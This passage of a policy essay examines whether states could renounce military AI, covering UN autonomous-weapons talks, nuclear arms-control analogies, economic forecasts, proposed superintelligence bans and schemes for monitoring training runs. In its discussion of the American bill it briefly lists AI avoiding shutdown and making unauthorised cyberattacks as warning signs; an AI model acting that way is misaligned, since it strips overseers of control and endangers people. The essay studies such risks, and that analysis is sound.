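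Withholding new versions can be a strong threat, because a model on a classified network does not change after delivery, while competing models improve every few months. The threat is weak if the customer can buy a competitor's next model instead.

### Elected governments and private suppliers

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The accusation has a sound principle behind it, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A firm that can refuse to let its model be used for surveillance could also refuse to help defend an ally because its executives dislike the government. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

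But a company that declines to sell something isn't making military policy if the government can buy it elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose one. The Pentagon's complaint was strongest in February 2026, when it had no ready substitute on its classified networks. The lack of a substitute was a good reason to find more suppliers, as the Pentagon then did, but a much weaker reason to forbid defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all, even on work unrelated to the military.

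A contract is also a poor way to decide how far the state may watch its citizens, because the protection lasts only as long as the government needs that supplier. Congress could set limits that apply to whichever model an agency uses, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Inspectors general and congressional committees could then check how agencies use models on classified networks, where developers can't see what is done with them.

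## Can states renounce military AI and keep civilian AI?

Limits set by Congress would bind only American agencies. A rival government would want promises it could hold the United States to, and would have to offer some in return. A state could promise not to build a military capability, not to field a class of weapon, or not to use AI for a particular decision.

| What a state gives up | Nuclear example | AI equivalent |
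|---|---|---|
| A capability | Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel | Not training or acquiring models that would be useful to an army |
| A class of weapon | Article II of the NPT bans nuclear explosives for most states | Not fielding weapons that choose and attack people by themselves |
| A use in decisions | China says it will never use nuclear weapons first | Not letting AI decide on a nuclear launch |

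Companies and armies want the same general models, so a state that gave up those models would lose much of its civilian AI too. The main international talks are about weapons and military decisions rather than the models themselves. No state with armed forces has publicly renounced military AI as a whole. Costa Rica comes closest, but only because it abolished its army in 1948.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

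News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons don't use AI, and that many military drones aren't autonomous, since an operator chooses the target. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore leave out most military AI, including planning tools such as Maven, as long as people made the final choice.

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023, they asked an expert group to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group therefore did not have to decide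 whether the agreement would be binding.

The group adopted its final report in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons. They still disagreed sharply about what to do with it. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding agreement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaigners wanted the work done in one year. China says it favours binding rules once conditions are ripe. A French researcher quoted by the newspaper considers this position deliberately ambiguous.

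The convention's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

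António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the possibility was "still open". The ICRC regretted the result. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

Supporters could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would no longer need Russian or American consent, but Russia and the United States never joined either of those treaties.

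### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, has voted on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The vote totals have changed less than the list of opponents. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against in 2023. Excélsior reports that by 2026 the opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained in both years. The 2024 and 2025 totals come from two reports by the Stop Killer Robots campaign, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states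 support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

The full Assembly votes again after the committee. It adopted the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In December 2025 the vote was 164 to six, with seven abstentions, and the United States voted against.

The American change of position might partly reflect more demanding texts, since the 2023 resolution mainly asked governments for their views, while the 2025 one looked ahead to negotiations. But American policy had evidently changed too, because the United States also turned against a much milder resolution on military AI in general, which only arranged informal discussions. It had supported that resolution in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, but a year later it called the text a step down an "unwelcome and unhelpful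 path". The Assembly still adopted it by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions.

### Voluntary rules for military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not.

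The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. They promise to test military AI, have senior officials oversee its riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These rules are sensible for an army that intends to use AI, but a government could follow all of them and still put AI in every headquarters and missile.

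### Human control of nuclear weapons

The narrowest promise concerns nuclear launches. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over such decisions. Their statement did not cover AI that detects incoming missiles or advises a president on how to respond, and it included no way to check compliance.

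In December 2025 the General Assembly went further and called for human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of them had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, so their votes don't show that they want machines to decide.

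Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a broader promise in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

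Human involvement in targeting can mean very different things. Early in the war with Iran, the United States struck about 340 targets a day. At that rate, one officer approving every target around the clock would have had just over four minutes for each, and ten officers on duty at all times would have had about 42 minutes per target. Either arrangement would keep a human involved, but an officer with four minutes could do little more than trust the computer.

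### Why civilian AI laws leave out armies

The main binding AI laws in Europe exclude military use. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". The exemption covers contractors as well as armies. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and a defence ministry, the company must follow the Act, but the ministry's military use remains exempt.

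EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state. The AI Act's preamble adds that international law is the more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) of the convention excludes national defence, which the organisation's 1949 founding statute had already placed outside its work.

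These exclusions reflect limits on what the two organisations may regulate, not a judgement that military AI is safe. Nuclear safeguards also leave out military activities, but they come with a promise not to make nuclear weapons. The European AI laws contain no equivalent promise.

### Lasers, submarines and bombers

Earlier limits on weapons offer some evidence of which promises states keep. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but that limits on particular uses have some potential. They argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrific it is, and that a limit is more likely to succeed if it is clear, armies can comply with it in practice, others can verify compliance, and only a few countries need to agree.

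The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers does well on most of these points. Its ban on lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently is easy to understand. The ban did not affect eye surgery or fibre-optic cables. Armies gave up little because they kept lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, and had other ways to stop an enemy soldier.

The ICRC concludes instead that the ban worked because states acted before the weapon had spread. Acting early probably helped, but it has not always been enough. In 1899, before anyone had flown an aeroplane, several governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Some major powers did not renew the promise, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

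Limits on submarines failed because crews could not realistically follow them. Treaties of the 1930s forbade submarines from sinking a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were safe. But a submarine had no room for these people, and surfacing to give a warning put it in danger. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor.

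Britain and Germany also held back from bombing each other's cities at first. Once they switched to night bombing, their crews often could not find a particular factory. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Scharre and Lamberth explain that restraint in both kinds of warfare broke down once these practical difficulties became clear.

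A rule that a human must approve every attack could face a similar problem. An enemy can jam the radio link used to approve a drone's attack, and the army would then have to call off the attack or break the rule. The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people is narrower and closer to the laser ban, because it would still allow some systems that shoot down missiles. But a drone that attacks trucks also kills their drivers, so states would have to decide whether the ban covers it.

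### Chemistry and biology

The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions come closer to renouncing the military use of a whole science. They ban weapons by purpose, and the civilian industries continued. Under the chemical convention, a toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks but can also be made into mustard gas, so an ink factory with far more of it than it could use would have to explain the excess.

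Negotiators could write a similar purpose test for AI, but quantity would be much less helpful in applying it. A hospital and an army can run identical copies of a model, and inspectors could infer little about what either is doing from the number of copies. The two conventions also required less of armies than a ban on military AI would. Armies gave up poison and disease as weapons, but they could keep using fuel, explosives, medicines and vaccines from the same industries. The closest equivalent for AI would be to ban a few kinds of attack and let armies use models for everything else.

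Even a ban with inspectors can be broken. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 of Syria's declared chemical weapons production facilities, but in September 2024 they still could not consider its declaration complete, according to a resolution in the UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. The resolution also condemned the use of chemical weapons since 2012 in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom.

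### What a civilian programme still lacks

Suppose one state has a nuclear power station, buys its fuel abroad, and has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. Another has data centres, programmers and its own copy of a strong AI model, but no military AI. The table shows what each would still need for military use.

| | Nuclear power to a bomb | Civilian AI to military analysis and planning | Civilian AI to autonomous drones |
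|---|---|---|---|
| Already has | Plutonium inside spent fuel, nuclear engineers | The model, chips and programmers | Chips and programmers |
| Must still build | A reprocessing plant, a metal workshop, a weapon and a means of delivery | A secure network, links to military data and perhaps a fine-tuned version | Armed drones, sensors, small vision models and a way to test them |
| What outsiders might notice | Missing fuel, or the new plant | Very little | Factories, tests and attacks |

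A medium-sized reactor discharges about 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Roughly 1% of this is plutonium, so a year's fuel contains some 200 kilograms, or 25 times the eight kilograms that the IAEA uses as its planning figure for a bomb. To separate eight kilograms, a state would have to dissolve at least 800 kilograms of fuel. In 1977, engineers at Oak Ridge estimated that an experienced team could build a minimal plant for this in four to six months, though critics thought the estimate optimistic. The IAEA's detection goal for spent fuel is shorter, at three months.

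A state that has renounced military AI but kept civilian AI can start military use by copying a civilian model's file. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 405 gigabytes at one byte each, and a server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory on the chips. One such server can therefore run the model for a small group of analysts, though thousands of users would need more servers.

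Making the model useful takes longer. Claude had been publicly available for about 20 months before the agreement that brought it onto American classified networks, although approvals and business negotiations took up much of that time. Converting from civilian to military use could therefore take months or years for both nuclear technology and AI. But the nuclear state has to build new industrial plants, while the AI state mostly does office computing that its companies already know how to do.

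An AI planning model that speeds up staff work is not equivalent to a nuclear bomb that can destroy a city. Autonomous drones are a fairer comparison because they are also weapons. A chatbot is a poor starting point for building them, so it is easier for a state to give up autonomous drones than military planning with AI.

### Limiting what others can see

If outsiders can't tell a military model from a civilian one, governments can limit actions instead of models, as Vaynman and Volpe suggest. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships. Neither side had to give up a ship, and crews could see violations for themselves, so neither had to admit inspectors. In 2022, the United States promised not to conduct missile tests that destroy satellites. It kept the missiles, but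 other countries can track the debris from any such test.

States could make similar rules for AI. They might keep armed autonomous boats a set distance from other countries' ships, or ban autonomous attacks in cities. Such rules would not affect civilian models or require a defence ministry to reveal its military models.

The drawback is that other states can detect a breach only after it has happened, and may miss it even then. A drone that chose its own target can leave the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered. A news article notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in an attack. Records from the drone could show this, but its owner would be reluctant to hand them over during a war.

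Late detection is tolerable if each breach does limited damage and the other side can respond. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of reprisal, more than international condemnation, restrains armies in war. A navy whose boats broke the distance rule could expect its rival's boats to do the same the next week. Reprisal offers much less protection against a nuclear launch ordered by a machine, since the missiles would already be in the air. To check beforehand that each was keeping a promise not to let machines order launches, the nuclear powers would have to show one another some of their launch procedures, which are among their most closely guarded secrets.

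## Why is AI harder for a state to forgo than the bomb?

A government can give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations, research reactors and cancer treatments, but if it gave up AI it would lose the civilian uses along with the military ones, while its rivals kept both. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Critics of such comparisons often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy.

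### Costs and benefits of giving up a technology

The argument fits into one inequality, which is only an illustration. A state gives up a technology if

B > M + sC

where B is what the state gains by giving it up, M is the military value it loses, C is the civilian value of the technology, and s is the share of that civilian value it loses, from 0 to 1. B might include a neighbour's matching promise, a supply of reactor fuel or an end to sanctions. It is larger if rivals give up the technology too, and M is larger if they don't.

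The numbers in this table are invented.

| | B | M | C | s | M + sC | Does the state give it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0.05 | 5.5 | Yes |
| AI | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0.9 | 14 | No |

Both rows have the same B, M and C, so the outcomes differ only because of s. With these values, the state gives up the technology only if it loses less than 10% of the civilian value, since (B − M) / C = 0.1. If C were 50, the limit would be 2%.

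A state that gives up the bomb loses only a small share of nuclear technology's civilian value, so this share (s) is slightly above zero. The loss arises because renunciation can come with limits on enrichment and reprocessing, as it has for South Korea's nuclear industry. For frontier AI, s is below one because a state could keep narrow software, such as programs that read X-rays.

### What the civilian uses are worth

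Nuclear reactors supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, down from about 17% in the mid-1990s, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Their output was a record 2,702 terawatt-hours, but total electricity supply had grown faster. At an assumed price of $100 per megawatt-hour, that output would be worth $270 billion, or roughly 0.2% of the world economy. Only 31 countries had working power reactors in June 2025, according to GreenTech Lead's *U.S., France, China, Russia, South Korea lead global nuclear power capacity*. For most NPT members, the civilian value of nuclear technology therefore lies in medicine and research. Countries such as Sweden get much more from nuclear power, but they kept their reactors when they gave up the bomb.

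AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, is near the bottom of that range. He expects AI to be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years, which would raise American GDP by about 1% over the period, according to MIT's Sloan School of Management.

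*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) arrives at a productivity gain of 20% over a decade with much the same formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average gain on those tasks × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu's inputs are roughly 5%, 27% and 57%, which multiply to about 0.8%, close to his published productivity estimate of 0.71%. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* uses 19.9%, 175% and 57%. The 19.9% covers all the tasks that AI could do, even where using it might not pay. The paper gets the 175% by starting from an 81% gain in experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and assuming that better models will keep cutting the time each task takes by 8% a year.

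But the formula's input is a cost saving, and no firm can save 175% of its labour costs. Someone who produces 175% more per hour spends about 64% less time on each task. With 64% as the input, the result is about 7%, or somewhat more if firms shift work towards the tasks that have become cheaper. This is still about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about American economic growth. The median answer in each group was 2.5% a year, compared with 2% in a typical medium-term official or private forecast. Experts expected growth of around 4% if AI came to surpass people at many mental and physical tasks. Scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek go as high as 18% a year.

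The table shows how much larger the economy would be after ten years at each rate than after ten years at 2%.

| Annual growth | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5% |
| 4% | 21% |
| 18% | 329% |

The first row may include growth unrelated to AI. AI Frontiers greatly understates the gap when it describes Korinek's figure as 25 times Acemoglu's, because it divides an annual growth rate by a ten-year total.

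*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the spread in forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, while most economists don't. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Their evidence is more direct because their respondents answered the same questions, whereas published forecasts often assume different kinds of AI. Their finding also means that even a government convinced that powerful AI was coming couldn't put a firm number on C.

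### What firms report so far

In the European Union, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was also 20%, but it was 52% among firms with 250 or more employees, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Among American firms of that size, the share rose from around 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, according to census data charted in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

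Most firms have yet to see much benefit. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years.

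If a government judged AI only by these results, C would be small and the government would lose fairly little by giving AI up. But giving up AI also means losing the later gains, which may be much larger.

### Electricity and military power

Technologies with uses across the economy have often taken decades to produce large gains. Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out in *Engines of Power* that electricity did not transform American factories until the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work.

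Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies affect armies slowly and through many applications, such as radio, searchlights and the aiming of guns, as well as through factories that can produce more weapons. An army therefore depends on civilian industry for engineers, equipment and experience. Ding and Dafoe call this the industrial dependency hypothesis.

They test it by comparing Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian army worked hard to promote electricity, training scientists, paying for research and buying more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. It did well in a few areas, and Japan sent officers to study its electric mines in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. Its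 operators lacked the skill to encrypt messages properly, so the Germans learned its marching orders. The Germans won decisively and captured 100,000 men.

Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the difference by itself. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which had few civilian uses at the time. Russia kept up much better in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric ones before the war, some as good as the best foreign ones. The check is imperfect because Russia relied on Germany for some of the engines. Ding and Dafoe also accept that one case can't support a general rule.

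If Ding and Dafoe are right, AI's military value (M) and civilian value (C) are linked. A state that banned civilian AI but kept a military laboratory might end up like the Russian army, with a few good applications but too few trained people to spread them. By contrast, they describe the connections between civilian and military nuclear technology as "muted". In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding extends the argument to economic power, which he thinks depends more on spreading general-purpose technologies such as AI than on inventing them first.

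In 2021, Ding and Dafoe suggested that AI's main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Their estimate could still be right even though American forces were using Claude in a war by 2026, since armies also had a few electrical devices long before electricity changed how they fought.

### Is it true that states cannot give up AI?

Few countries have a company that trains frontier models, and the rest already depend on foreign models. Portugal, for instance, could promise never to train a frontier model, and its banks and hospitals could go on using American or Chinese ones, so s in the inequality would be close to zero. Ding's argument that most of a technology's benefit comes from using it widely supports this, because a country can use a technology widely without inventing it.

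The drawback of using foreign models is dependence on the supplier. Foreign users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of an American order. Models with downloadable weights reduce this risk, but a country that relies on them has to wait for someone else to publish the next one.

Europe has similarly given up largely on growing genetically modified crops while still using them. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. But Europe imports millions of tonnes of genetically modified soya a year to feed its animals.

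Germany gave up nuclear power, which had supplied more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010. It decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and shut the last three in April 2023, soon after losing most of its Russian gas. According to the World Nuclear Association, four of the seven reactors that closed worldwide in 2025 also closed for political reasons.

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, collected more examples in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), including human cloning and geoengineering. She argues from them that people often hold back from technologies that look valuable, so slowing AI is not as hopeless as many assume. The examples show that governments will accept economic losses for safety or ethical reasons. But Germany could replace its reactors with other sources of electricity, and its neighbours gained no military advantage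 over it by keeping theirs. Such cases are weaker evidence about a technology where M and sC are both large.

Governments also accept large costs when they think their security requires it. In 2025, NATO members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. If Acemoglu is right, giving up AI would leave a country about 1% poorer after ten years, which is less than the planned increase in many of those budgets.

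A state could therefore give up AI, and most could forgo developing frontier models without losing much. But a government that expects large gains from using AI, and sees its rivals keeping it, has very little reason to stop using it.

### Giving up only superintelligence

Some campaigners want states to keep the AI they have and give up only superintelligence, usually defined as AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. The following month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about superintelligence, published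 a draft treaty.

Politicians took up the idea in 2026, with bills in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison (HK01, 2026, *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*).

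| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | Developing superintelligence, until the two conditions are met | All other AI |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP and some research on better methods | Existing models, and smaller new ones with monitoring |
| American bill | Superintelligence and systems that show warning signs of it, and for now all development above 10^25 FLOP | Smaller models, and larger ones once safety reviews exist |

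Under these proposals, the state would keep its present models, so s would be much smaller. B would be larger for a government that fears losing control of superintelligent systems, because it would protect itself from its own systems as well as a rival's. That protection would be incomplete if the rival kept developing them.

Critics reply that nobody can say where superintelligence begins. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call it "an ambiguous and unproven concept". They argue that even the oldest nuclear bomb transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more useful as its performance improves, so there is no obvious place to stop. They accept that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead. But a government that believed this would also think it more dangerous to stop while a rival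 continued, so M would rise along with B.

HK01 reports that the American bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that exceeds human mental performance in most fields. The bill's warning signs include avoiding shutdown, making unauthorised cyberattacks and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Regulators would have to decide which fields count and how much help with weapons design is too much. The term has also become confusing because the US government, under an executive order of September 2026, now calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Willison found that the Census Bureau had started asking firms whether they use "Super Intelligence" for tasks such as customer service.

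Drafters can avoid most of this argument by setting a numerical limit well below the level they fear, as MIRI's draft treaty does. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, took 38 times as much training compute as the treaty would allow. Inspectors could apply such a limit without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence, but states would have to give up many ordinary models that companies would like to train, so a clearer and safer limit makes s larger.

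Another objection is that the next model is also a product its developer plans to sell. Developers such as Anthropic need growing sales to pay for their computing, and they compete partly by releasing better models. A company can't easily tell investors that it will stop improving its product, and a government that forced it to stop would lose expected growth and tax revenue.

The slow spread of electricity suggests a partial answer. Firms could go on finding uses for existing models for years after developers stopped training new ones. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study, who use AI for an hour and a half a week, have plainly not exhausted what it can do. A halt would therefore hurt the economy less than it hurt the developers, whose customers could run old models on cheaper chips or switch to free models. This answer is weaker for cybersecurity, where a country with older models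 would be exposed to attackers with newer ones.

Others want to slow development without giving anything up for good. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies and governments to pace work at the frontier. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argued for an immediate ban instead of waiting for "another warning shot". On 4 November, the day after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged her party to make a pause in advanced AI its first priority, HK01 reports. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

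Most governments would give up little in the short term by signing a ban on superintelligence, because nobody in their countries is close to building it. The United States and China would give up the most, because they have most of the leading developers and each has the most to fear from the other's developers.

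## Could an Atoms for Peace bargain work for AI?

Most countries can't train a frontier model but want to use one. The United States and its allies control most of the chips needed, and could ask for promises in return for access, as the suppliers of reactors did. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe, an American legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposed an exchange of this kind, modelled on Eisenhower's speech.

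### Chips for Peace and an IAEA for AI

Under O'Keefe's plan, member states would hold their own frontier developers to a common safety standard. They would share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, through subsidised use of models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. They would also keep high-risk systems away from non-members, partly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing.

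A central body would agree on the standards, and each state would write them into its own law. To check compliance, the body's experts could carry out inspections, members could assess one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

Others have proposed an IAEA for AI. Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI did so in 2023, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has pointed to the agency as an example. Most of the proposals would have an international body set safety standards and check that developers meet them.

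| | Nuclear bargain | Chips for Peace | IAEA for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What recipients get | Reactors, fuel and training | Use of models, computing capacity or money | In some versions, research and technical help |
| What they promise | No nuclear explosives | Safety rules at home and no risky exports to outsiders | To meet safety standards |
| What inspectors can check | The amount and location of nuclear material | National rules and the largest users of computing | Developers' tests and large training runs |
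| What suppliers can withdraw | Fuel, parts and help | Chips, cloud access and new models | Whatever members agree to withhold |

Neither AI proposal includes a promise of peaceful use. O'Keefe's standards are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or people losing control of AI, and a member could meet them while using AI throughout its army. He also expects governments to find it harder to regulate their own AI development than that of private companies. Chips for Peace would give members access in return for following safety rules. Suppliers could add a ban on military use, but they would need a way to check compliance and something they could take back if a recipient broke the ban.

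### Chips, cloud access and model weights

Leased reactor fuel gives a supplier lasting influence, because a power reactor has to refuel every year or two and can't run for long if deliveries stop. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station under an agreement to take it back after use, along with the plutonium that has formed in it.

| Offer | What the recipient holds | What the supplier can do later | Closest nuclear equivalent |
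|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access | An account | Close it within minutes | Leased reactor fuel |
| Chips | Machines that need only electricity | Refuse repairs, replacements and newer chips | A reactor that runs on the buyer's own uranium |
| Model weights | A file it can copy | Withhold the next version | Engineering designs |

Cloud access is even easier to cut off than leased fuel, which suits the supplier but gives the recipient good reason to worry. A country that loses its fuel supplier has months to find another, whereas foreign users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 almost at once in June 2026. A government might therefore accept cloud access for its schools but not for its tax office.

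A threat to cut off supply is also weak if another supplier will step in. The United States stopped fuelling India's Tarapur power station after a 1978 American law required wider inspections than India would accept. France took over as supplier in the early 1980s. In AI, Chinese developers already give away capable models.

Chips keep working without the supplier's help, although they become outdated. O'Keefe mentions a more speculative option, mechanisms on the chip that prevent some uses. *How to Catch a GPU* lists one version, offline licensing, in which a chip periodically needs new authorisation. If engineers could secure such a lock against a government with its own laboratories, chips would become more like leased fuel.

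Model weights are the worst thing to share for a supplier that wants to keep its influence. O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing would let a state leave the agreement and keep the computing power and weights it had received. The supplier could then only withhold later models.

Whatever AI assistance a country gets, its civilian use will build some military capacity. Suppose a supplier donates a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips for hospitals and schools. Local engineers learn to run it and fine-tune models, and ministries convert their records into a form models can use. The defence ministry could later hire the engineers and use the chips at night. Running at 40% of their top speed, the chips could perform 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, in 29 days.

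Fuhrmann found that nuclear assistance also trains people, but they would still lack bomb material. The staff of the donated data centre, however, would need little more for military analysis and planning. If the country had only cloud access, it would lose the model when the supplier closed the account but keep its trained staff and organised data. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, recommends that the United States help countries get useful AI applications, partly so that they feel less need for frontier computing of their own.

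### How inspectors could monitor training

A recipient or a rival could instead promise not to train large models in secret. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of compute and let each other monitor those runs. Both could continue developing AI, but neither would take the other by surprise. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would use similar monitoring to enforce a ban.

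Drawing on these proposals and *How to Catch a GPU*, monitoring could work like this:

1. Each state declares its AI chips and puts them in registered data centres.
2. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to those data centres.
3. Governments search for data centres that nobody has declared.
4. A developer announces a large training run in advance, including how many chips it will use and for how long.
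5. Instruments record the data centre's power use, heat and network traffic. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates constantly, while chips that answer users' questions need much less contact, so inspectors could also limit the connections between chips to prevent large training runs.
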